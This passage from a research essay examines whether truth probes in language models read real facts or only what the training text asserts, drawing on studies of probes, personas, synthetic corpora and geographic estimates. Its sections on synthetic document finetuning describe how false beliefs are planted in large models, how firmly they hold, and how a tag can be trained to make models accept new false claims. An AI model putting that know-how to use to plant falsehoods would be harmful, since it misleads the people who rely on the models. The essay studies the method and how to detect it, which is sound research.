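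The experiment shows that a simple probe can read the right answer even when the model gives a speaker's wrong one. This is good evidence against the idea that truth probes only predict what the model will say next. But Bob's rule for sums is a weaker test, because the model has to work out the correct total to tell whether the first digit is one too high. Since the model needs the truth to compute Bob's answer, it isn't surprising that a probe can find it. The rule about negation words is a better test, because the model can apply it without knowing whether the sentences contradict each other.

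The finetuning also taught the model the correct answers under Alice's name and made only small changes to its parameters. Adding Bob's mistakes at the end, in response to his name, may have been the easiest way to fit both sets of answers. Smith and colleagues suspect that another model, finetuned to give wrong answers to users with a certain name, learned this kind of conditioned response.

A false belief that nearly all writers share is a much harder case. The text doesn't attribute it to one person, and few or no texts give the right answer. A model trained on such a corpus can predict the shared belief without first working out the truth. Even if the model did work out the truth, a researcher would still need reliable answers, like Alice's, to fit a probe. The researcher would probably take labels from textbooks in the same corpus, so a probe that learned to reproduce them could be the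 human simulator that Christiano and colleagues warned about.

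## Experiments that change the training text while the world stays the same

Mallen and colleagues added one unreliable speaker to their models' training. Researchers can also write the whole corpus, or train an existing model further on thousands of new documents. They control how often each claim appears, who makes it and how much other text contradicts it. The facts stay the same, so if a probe's output for a claim changes, the text must be the cause. These experiments can show which features of the text lead a model to treat a claim as true, though not whether it could learn about the world without text, since it has no other source.

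### Why tracking truth helps prediction

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* formulates this idea mathematically and tests it on small models.

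The researchers first looked for the pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Of the mentions with a definite label, 2.1 per cent were "certain-false". If these fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.090 per cent. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an event happened according to the article, and the annotators did not check the facts. For example, an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place would contain a certain-false event.

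The researchers invented a language to study the idea without the style and topics of real text. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example could represent "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability p, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, a program picks both at random.

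Suppose that a model has memorised the correct attributes and must predict the last token, which could be any of A attributes. If it uses the first pair to work out whether the example is true, it can predict the last token with certainty in true examples, at no loss. In false examples it has to spread its probability evenly, which costs log₂ A bits. Its average loss is

(1 − p) log₂ A.

A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct attribute a probability of about p and divide the remaining 1 − p among the others. It loses −log₂ p bits in true examples and log₂ A − log₂(1 − p) bits in false ones, so its average loss is

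(1 − p) log₂ A − p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The difference between the two is the saving from keeping track of truth:

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This result is exact only in the limit of very many attributes, but it is close for 512. At that number, with p at 0.5, the loss falls by 0.99 bits, from 5.49 to 4.50, and the formula gives 1 bit. The reduction is only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent of examples are true, and zero if all of them are. So on this account, a truth direction is worth learning only because the corpus contains false statements.

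### Stored and observed attributes

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on examples with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and p at 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model memorised the attributes and gave the correct one a probability near 1, even in false examples. Only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, did a linear probe abruptly become able to separate true examples from false ones. At around the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the first pair was false. The separation took longer to appear with p at 0.999 and never appeared with p at 1.

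In a simplified version with one layer, one can follow how the model compares the two attributes. It looks up the attribute it has stored for the first subject and subtracts the attribute that it has just read:

remainder = b₁ u(stored) − b₂ u(observed)

Here u is the vector for an attribute, and b₁ and b₂ are positive numbers. When both are 1, the remainder is zero if the attributes match and has squared length 2 if they differ, so false examples have longer hidden states. The network then rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. Because the remainder is small after a true pair, the part that predicts the last token ends up larger than after a false pair, and the prediction is more confident. The rescaling also makes truth readable by a linear probe. The researchers prove that without it, no such probe could separate true from false examples at the first attribute.

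Small transformers went through the same two phases when the researchers trained them on pairs of English sentences, such as ones about where people work. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary language models may use a different mechanism, but Llama 3 8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. After two false sentences, it assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct last word of the next sentence than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to its hidden states tended to raise that probability again. These results are only modest support for the hypothesis, because a model that continued whatever pattern its prompt set would show the same drop.

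In these experiments, the "true" attribute means the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. Suppose 99 per cent of the examples about France gave Rome as its capital. The model would store Rome, detect a mismatch when given "France, Paris" and represent the pair as false. The derivation would still hold, because it doesn't depend on which city is actually the capital. If a model trained on the geological literature of 1925 worked in this way, it would store the claim that continents don't move and treat Wegener's theory as a mismatch. It would then assign a lower probability to the rest of his text agreeing with the textbooks.

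### Recognising truthful sources

A model that can identify reliable sources might do better than one that follows the majority. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group sources into "personas" by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The BBC and the New York Times might belong to one persona and conspiracy websites to another. A model that has identified the persona behind a text can predict the text's claims on other subjects. This would help explain why probe results often match reference works rather than popular myths, since encyclopaedic writers could form a recognisable group even where most people repeat the myth. But Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in a field, so their hypothesis is by definition about expert consensus.

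They used TruthfulQA to look for signs of a truthful persona in Alpaca. A probe on the question alone predicted somewhat better than chance whether the model's answer would be true. They then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions. Human judges found that its share of truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 32 to 58 per cent. Finetuning on false answers lowered the share to 7 per cent, and finetuning on ordinary trivia lowered it to between 15 and 21 per cent.

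The test questions were on different facts from the training questions, so the model can't have learned the answers during finetuning. It may instead have learned a pattern in the test, such as that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On 83 misconceptions from another collection, finetuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

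The researchers had more control over two artificial corpora of equations. Each equation names its source and uses an invented operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator might mean addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, or subtraction, which gives 1. The researchers chose the true meaning of each operator at random. In one corpus, two sources nearly always used the true meaning, and two nearly always used the false one. In the other, each source was right about a different set of operators, so no group of sources was generally truthful.

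Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each corpus and fitted probes to predict whether the model was about to give the true answer. They fitted the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the corpus contained a truthful group, and their results varied more when it didn't.

A related experiment showed the model how a new source used three operators, then tested its predictions of how the source would use a fourth. When the corpus contained a truthful group and the new source had been right about the first three operators, the model predicted that the source would also be right about the fourth. Without such a group, the model predicted that the source would be wrong, because the known source it most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator.

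This experiment shows that shared features can give a model a general representation of truthfulness, but that this representation may have little to do with truth. Since the researchers chose the true meanings at random, they could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing any of the equations. The probe detects which group a source belongs to, and only the labels determine which group is right. In the geological literature of 1925, for example, the sources that wrote most formally and agreed most with one another would have been the experts who wrongly rejected continental drift.

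Just before the model answered, Joshi and colleagues' probes could read the true answer with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 per cent, whichever source was speaking. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 per cent. The model had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that suited the source. This result is more encouraging for anyone hoping to find a correct minority view in a model, because the model might represent that view in the same way, but a researcher would still have to work out which view was right.

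### Random errors and consistent errors

In the averaging calculation, pooling many writers removed scattered errors but strengthened shared ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training on text has a similar effect. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its current version withdraws the central argument of the first.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems with worked solutions. In the main corpora, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions are equally common. In one corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule.

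To see which solution a model prefers, one might compare the probability of the correct solution with that of a wrong one. This comparison is misleading when a mistake can take many forms. Suppose that a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among ten wrong ones. The correct solution is then ten times as probable as any single wrong one, although the model has only reproduced how often the corpus is right. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have generated:

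share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take. The table gives the percentage share of the correct solution. The last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions are the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors | Consistent false rule | Consistent false rule, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
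| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

With random errors, the largest of these models favours the correct solution only moderately. Comparing the correct solution with only the one wrong solution in the corpus would have given 77.6 per cent instead of 59.0. The smaller models' low scores are hard to interpret, because these models give a lot of probability to solutions that were not in their training text. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related corpus without errors, wrong answers received about a third of the probability.

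When the false rule was consistent, no model tended to assign the correct solution a higher probability than the false one. The scores were slightly below 50 per cent mainly because the false solutions tend to be shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a larger corpus, also scored within one percentage point of 50. When 60 per cent of the solutions in the corpus were false, the models assigned the false solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs. This rose to 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent of the solutions were false.

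Krestnikov found a similar result with ordinary prose. He consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. When new paragraphs were paired with their altered versions, the models preferred the original in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

### The failed compression tests

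The first version of Krestnikov's paper attributed models' preference for correct solutions to compression. One true rule covers all the correct solutions, while a model has to store random errors one by one. If that were right, the more information a false system takes to describe, the more strongly models should disfavour it. Krestnikov ran two tests of this prediction, and it failed both.

In one test, the corpus contained several false rules for each type of problem, and a program chose among them at random. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct solution rose from 47 to 79 per cent, which Krestnikov originally presented as his main evidence. But the correct solution's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent, so the models had divided the same probability between more wrong solutions.

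The other test used a single false rule of adjustable length, which replaces the product of two numbers a and b by

a × b + T[|a| mod L].

T is a table of L fixed numbers, so a larger L means more to store. In the 86-million-parameter model, as L rose from 1 to 64, the correct solution's score against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent. Its score against all the wrong solutions the table could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for his experiments rather than their result.

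A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more. Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers the same but changed how they were assigned in the corpus. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct answer's share was 54 to 57 per cent when the wrong answer was picked at random, and 43 to 45 per cent when it depended on a single digit in the problem. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the digit determined, so the models had not switched to the false system. They may have become less confident in the correct answer.

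The finding about consistent errors has one exception. With L at 1, the adjustable rule adds the same number every time, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct solution had a share of 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model and 62.6 per cent in the smallest one. Unlike the other false rules, this one changes only the first multiplication and leaves the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception. Perhaps the rule has less effect because it conflicts with the ordinary arithmetic around it, but this is untested.

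The models were fairly small and Krestnikov fitted no probes, so these results are evidence only about outputs. They do suggest that text prediction does not inherently favor truth over an equally common and equally consistent falsehood. However, most of his false rules conflicted only with the correct solutions to the same problems in the corpus, whereas a false claim about the real world usually conflicts with many other texts.

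### Planting false facts in a large model

Retraining a large model from scratch for every false claim would be too expensive, so researchers add the claims by training a finished model further. In synthetic document finetuning, they first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. Another language model then generates many documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and scientific papers, that treat this description as fact. The researchers then train the finished model to predict these documents, just as it was trained to predict its original corpus.

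Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to plant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim they used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They grouped the claims into four grades of plausibility, from claims about events after the model's training cutoff, which no earlier text could contradict, to claims that conflict with basic science or history.

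Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly the model held a claim, which they call belief depth, by checking whether it applied the claim in other tasks, whether it kept to the claim under challenge, and whether its hidden states for the claim resembled those for true statements. One planted claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is about 350°F. They gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get. The model generally used planted claims in such tasks, except for some of the least plausible ones. It also mostly kept to them after the researchers told it that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense.

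Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and checked that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements. None of these involved the planted claims. They then applied the probe to pairs of answers, one matching the planted claim and one matching the real fact. For most claims, the probe usually labelled the planted answer true and the correct one false. It did this much less reliably for the claims that most blatantly contradict basic knowledge.

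A flipped probe doesn't show that the model will keep asserting a claim, though. Slocum and colleagues also stated false claims in an instruction at the start of the conversation, without changing the model's parameters. The probe flipped on most of these claims too, but the model often stopped asserting them when the researchers challenged it. So the probe gave similar results for claims learned from thousands of documents and claims given only in the instruction.

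### Detecting the planted claims

Slocum and colleagues also tried to find a direction that would expose the planted claims. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had planted nothing. They then fitted what they call adversarial probes, using labels that marked the planted falsehoods as false. Each probe trained on 59 of the subjects and had to classify statements about the remaining one. Most planted falsehoods were still detectable, but the most plausible ones were not:

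| Kind of claim | Example | Standard probe usually labels it true | Adversarial probe detects it as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of states in January 2025 | yes | no |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | yes | in 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | yes | yes |
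| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | not for the most extreme claims | yes |

The probes behind the adversarial results may partly detect how the planted claims got into the model, so the results may not show that the model internally represents many of those claims as false. The planted true claims help to control for this, because a probe that only detected synthetic documents would mislabel them. But when Slocum and colleagues examined one of the probes, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may have picked up on their tone.

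Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. They translated states from the middle layers into the words that these states make more likely later on, and counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". These words appeared more often in the translations when the original model's prompt contained a false claim. After a model was finetuned on synthetic documents about one false claim, that claim no longer produced this increase, but other false claims still did. Finetuning on one falsehood therefore seems to make the model treat that claim as true while preserving its general distinction between true and false.

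Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim placed between special tags in the prompt. When they later put a new false claim between the same tags, the model's middle layers processed it much like a true one. Excluding answers that named the prompt as their source, the model trained on 10,000 claims acted on new claims in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. An arbitrary tag can therefore serve as a sign that a claim is trustworthy, provided the training text consistently presents what follows as fact. But a lack of words like "false" is weak evidence of belief, since a model could also learn to use the claims without checking them.

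### How much the other text matters

The results for the four grades of claim suggest that a truth probe tracks the text the model learned from, and that a falsehood is harder to plant the more of that text it contradicts. Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern across individual claims. The probability the original model gave the false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the finetuned model held the claim (R² of about 0.6 on most measures). The least plausible claims also took more documents to plant.

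The synthetic documents for one claim total about 20 million tokens, however, while the original corpora of such models contain trillions. A small amount of concentrated text at the end of training can evidently outweigh a good deal of older text, so the result doesn't depend only on the number of texts. Planting a claim in a finished model may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the same documents had been in its corpus from the beginning. Krestnikov's models avoid this problem because they were trained on the true and false solutions together, but they are much smaller.

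The apparent authority of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and the model's belief in the planted claims was about equally strong in each case. Belief was stronger when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed on its details. This seems to count against Joshi and colleagues' proposal that models learn the truth by recognising reliable sources, though it isn't a direct test, because all the synthetic documents supported the false claim. A better test would have reputable and disreputable sources contradict each other equally often, then check which sources the probe's output matches.

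### Could a deceived observer do any better?

Truth probes that follow what the training text asserts may still read beliefs about the world, because people who try hard to find out about the world can also be deceived by what they read. Suppose someone replaced every cookbook in a town with a forgery that gives 450°F for cakes. A careful resident who had never baked would come to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. A scanner that could read her beliefs should show that she considers this true. We would still say that her belief was about cakes, even though she got it from forged cookbooks.

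Smith and colleagues argue that a model can be wrong about an event simply because its training data ended too early, and that a detector for claims the model knows are false should not react to such a mistake. By the same standard, a probe that reads a model's beliefs should flip when the model has learned a false claim. The flips in Slocum and colleagues' experiments therefore show that the probe does not detect truth independently of what the model learned from. The probe may still read the model's best estimate of how the world is, based on the evidence in its text.

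A deceived observer differs from someone who merely repeats the majority in how she treats conflicting evidence. If the resident also reads that cakes burn easily at high temperatures, she should begin to doubt the cookbooks. The evidence that language models do this is mixed. Models resist the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but many physics texts state the inverse square law, so a model could resist the claim without drawing any inferences. Even so, a model finetuned on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but still identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the mistake in a text.

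The claim about Roman concrete tests inference better. Air contains only about two parts per million of methane, so a reader with some chemistry could work out that the claim is implausible even if no text contradicted it. But the standard probe usually flipped on claims of this grade. When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model trained on the cake claim think at length before answering, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The models had access to both the chemistry and the common advice, but neither was enough to outweigh thousands of consistent documents.

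A more decisive experiment would plant two falsehoods that equally few texts explicitly deny. One would conflict with many measurements reported elsewhere in the corpus, and the other with none. If the probe flipped equally readily on both, the model would seem to reflect what its text asserts. If the probe flipped less readily on the one that conflicts with the measurements, the model would seem to use evidence about the world. Old scientific literature already contains similar falsehoods, such as the claim that continents don't move.

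## Hidden states compared with measured quantities

When a probe predicts a number, its errors have a size and a direction, unlike those of a probe that classifies claims as true or false. Some numbers, such as a city's latitude, have also been measured independently of what anyone believes. Researchers have fitted numerical probes for places, dates and economic statistics. Many fit well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has encoded the measured quantity.

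### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six large sets of names with known places or dates. They ran each name through versions of Llama 2 and saved the hidden state at the name's last token. Then they fitted a linear regression, which works like a truth probe but gives a number instead of a probability. With one hidden state in each row of A and the true values in Y, the regression looks for the weights W that minimise

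‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training names. The table gives R² on names left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the average every time.

| Names | Count | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
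| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Adding a question about a place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve the place's rough location whenever the name appears in the prompt.

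Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could predict places' coordinates even if the model had no map. Suppose the hidden state only marks which country a place is in. The regression could use the latitudes in its training labels to give each country's mark a weight equal to that country's latitude. It would then put every Italian town in the middle of Italy.

To check this, they refitted the probe repeatedly, leaving out one country each time. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when a place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map,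 because the model could produce the same result by marking which regions places belong to, if those regions cross borders.

### Maps in word counts

In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using only counts of which words occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark object that such studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that Word2Vec was a strong competitor to the language models of the time at predicting cities' coordinates. Word2Vec gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on its neighbours in text.

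Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the same comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data. He represented each name by the average of its words' fixed vectors, so no network processed the name. These vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Some of the associations behind the result have little to do with location itself. For instance, the vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for names of western places are closer to those for names of American universities.

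Llama's advantage comes mostly from identifying the right country or century. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of about 0.96, which is higher than any of the probes. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. Within centuries, no method exceeded 0.12. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which are separate for people or places that share a name, did about as well as Llama on year of death and came within about 0.11 of it on coordinates.

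However, Llama contains some finer geography. Barenholtz removed from its hidden states everything that a linear function of the country could predict. New probes fitted to the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So country membership and simple word associations don't account for everything the model has learned about places.

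It would also be a mistake to treat word associations and the world as rival explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how counts of neighbouring words come to contain a map. They assume that how often two place names occur together depends only on how common each name is and how far apart the places are:

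P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

They prove that if C has a suitable form and the places are evenly spaced, word vectors fitted to these counts vary in smooth waves across the map. A linear probe can recover the coordinates by adding up the waves. Real places are unevenly spaced, but the main patterns for the US states in word vectors and in a language model were close to those the assumption predicts.

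In another experiment, they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the counts for English Wikipedia. The vectors for the months still formed a circle in calendar order, because the use of many other words varies with the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The season is a common cause of these patterns, as the location of Hanoi was in the example of the timetable, the memoir and the shipping contract.

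Word counts can therefore carry information about the real world or about a fictional one. Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. If every writer had used the same faulty atlas, the word counts in their texts would presumably reflect its errors.

### County and firm statistics

Far fewer texts contain clues to how many of a county's mortgages are in arrears than to where a city is. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), working at the Bank of England, tested statistics of this kind. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They compared the number the model wrote next with the estimate of a linear regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For counties, they fitted the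 regression on some US states and tested it on others.

The table gives rank correlations between the estimates and the official figures for some of the variables. A value of 1 means that both put the counties or firms in the same order.

| Statistic | Regression on hidden states | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|
| County population | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| County unemployment rate | 0.63 | 0.65 |
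| County income per person | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| County mortgages at least 90 days in arrears | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| County businesses per 100,000 people | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Firm's total assets | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Firm's ratio of costs to revenue | 0.61 | −0.03 |
| Firm's share price relative to book value | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The written answers were about as accurate as the regression on familiar statistics and much less accurate on obscure ones, where the model tended to repeat a few values. With only 50 labelled examples, the regression beat the written answers on nearly all variables. Letting a model reason before it answered did not consistently help. The reasoning model wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary version, but a regression on the ordinary version's hidden states was still more accurate on most variables.

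Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". This could mean that the hidden state contains an estimate of mortgage arrears that the model does not output. Alternatively, the hidden state may only describe the county in general, including its region and wealth, while the regression learns from the labels how arrears depend on these characteristics.

Their other experiments suggest that both happen. If the model stored its estimates in a common format, a probe fitted on other statistics should also be able to read arrears, but such probes usually did worse than the written answers. For firms, prompts containing little more than the company's name worked about as well on most variables as prompts that named the statistic, so those probes probably relied on a general description of the firm. For counties and other regions, naming the statistic helped, which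 suggests that the model retrieves information specific to that statistic. Buckmann and colleagues also fitted a probe without official figures for the target statistic, using the model's written answers as rough labels together with official figures for the other statistics. This probe did on average 7.2 percentage points better than the written answers, so some of the information about the target must come from the model.

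A probe's estimates can be useful even when it assembles them from correlated facts. When Buckmann and colleagues added hidden states to standard methods for filling in missing county data, the average error fell by 14 per cent. But if a probe has learned from official figures that poor counties have more arrears, its estimates don't show that the model had learned that relationship.

Fitting to official figures can also hide a false belief. Suppose that the hidden state contains only the public's estimate p of each county's unemployment rate, and that this estimate depends on the official rate o as follows:

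p = a + b × o

If the public's estimate p equals a + b times the official rate, the regression can recover the official rate exactly, as (p − a) / b. For example, if people believe every rate is double the official one, the regression halves their estimates and fits perfectly, although the model has encoded only popular belief. The fit suffers only if people's errors vary between counties in a way that the regression can't undo. High correlations alone therefore can't show whether a model has learned the official figures or the public's estimates.

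### The inflation probe and the birds

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers read too much into probes like these. In one demonstration, they recovered a rough world map from an untrained network, but they had included noisy coordinates in its input, while Llama receives only names. The demonstration shows that a regression can recover information already in the input, but not that names alone would be enough. When Bao and colleagues replaced a language model's parameters with random numbers, their truth probes did little better than guessing.

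The other demonstration, which is harder to answer, uses a small language model that other researchers had finetuned to classify sentences from the US central bank by whether they favour tighter monetary policy. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes that predicted consumer price inflation from the model's hidden states. They then wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and matching sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, such as a warning that the number of doves must return to target to avoid "dovelation". Predicted inflation was higher for rising prices than for falling ones. It was also higher for rising numbers of birds than for falling numbers, though the difference was somewhat smaller.

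This is good evidence that the probe responds partly to language about increases and decreases, regardless of what is changing. It is weaker evidence about the model, because the probe was trained only on central bank sentences and so was never penalized for responding to doves, and a regression outputs a number for every input. The model might distinguish prices from birds along another direction, which a probe could learn to use if its training data included bird sentences labelled as unrelated to inflation. The inflation probe was also weak, since it did not predict significantly better than a simple extrapolation from past values.

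Interventions test whether the model uses the information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron, one of the small computing units inside a layer, whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron's activity at different values. The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. When they set a second neuron, related to location, to zero, the model became worse at predicting "Europe" after text such as "the highest mountain in".

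A probe that only picked up a coincidence of wording probably would not lead researchers to neurons with these effects. The interventions show that the model uses dates and places, but not where that information came from. If most fans had misdated an album and the model had learned their date, the neuron could work the same way.

### The direction of the mistakes

A probe's errors may be more informative than its correct predictions. If a model has learned a noisy version of the real map, the probe's errors should be unrelated to the errors people make. If the model has instead learned what people believe, the probe's errors should tend in the same direction as people's.

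Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that text-trained models reflect how people perceive colours, and Karkada and colleagues note that language models arrange hues in a wheel, which matches human vision better than it matches wavelength. Matching human vision isn't a mistake here, because colour words describe how things look to people. Geography is a better test of whether models encode the world or human beliefs about it, since people can be wrong about a city's latitude.

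In a 1978 study by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, people in San Diego drew the direction to Reno, Nevada. Most drew it towards the northeast, although Reno lies to the northwest. Stevens and Coupe attributed this to people remembering where the states are and working out the cities' positions from that, since most of Nevada is east of most of California. The psychologist Barbara Tversky described another common error. People imagine Europe and the United States as level with each other, so they place Rome south of Philadelphia, although Rome is about two degrees further north.

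Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, gave 14 questions about such directions to three models that have since been replaced, asking each question ten times. In seven of the questions, they expected people to go wrong:

| Model | Correct where people tend to err | Correct on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.7% | 85.7% |
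| GPT-4 | 32.9% | 85.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 88.6% |

When asked for the direction from San Diego to Reno, GPT-3.5 was right eight times, GPT-4 twice and Llama 2 never. All 30 answers for Rome to Philadelphia were wrong, and the most common was "northwest", which implies that Rome is south of Philadelphia.

These results fit the hypothesis that the models repeat popular errors, but there are few questions and the most striking one is ambiguous. A plane taking the shortest route from Rome to Philadelphia sets off northwest, because the route curves over the Atlantic. The models also answered "northwest" for Lisbon to New York, where it is correct, so it may be their default answer for trips from Europe to America. Written answers also don't show what the hidden states contain. GPT-4 gave the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto but still got the direction between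 them wrong.

No published study appears to have run the test on hidden states. A latitude probe would avoid the ambiguity about routes, because a researcher could compare its values for Rome and Philadelphia. But the two cities differ by only about 200 km in latitude, while the median error of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 probe is about 760 km. A single pair would be almost useless as evidence, so the researcher would need people's estimates for hundreds of cities.

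She would also have to allow for shortcuts that the model might share with people. A probe that knows only which state a city is in would put Reno east of San Diego, even if no text had ever made that mistake. The same shortcut with countries puts Toronto north of Portland, again like most people. Rome and Philadelphia make a better test, because Italy lies further north on average than the United States. A probe that relied on countries would get that pair right, while one that followed popular belief would get it wrong. For many cities at once, she could estimate

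probe's error = a + β × people's error + γ × country-average error,

where each error is an estimated latitude minus the true one, and the last term is the error from placing every city at its country's average. A β near 1 would mean that the probe errs as people do, beyond what the shortcut explains, and a β near 0 that it doesn't. If the probe's errors typically varied by 7 degrees and people's by 3, estimating β with a standard error of 0.1 would take roughly 540 cities.

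Even then, the labels remain a problem. If people place all of Europe too far south by the same amount, a probe fitted on the true latitudes of some European cities will correct the shift for the others. Leaving Europe out of the fitting doesn't solve this. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method predicted its coordinates less accurately than the continent's average coordinates would have. A fairer comparison would fit one probe to true latitudes and another to many people's average guesses, then test both on new cities. If people guess mainly by country, their guesses will be easier to predict than the true latitudes, so the researcher should compare how well each probe predicts differences between cities in the same country.

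## Models trained only on text from the past

Historical language models let researchers study cases like continental drift, where the experts in the corpus were wrong about the world. Such cases also have an advantage over planted false facts, because the scientists of the time published their evidence along with their mistaken conclusions.

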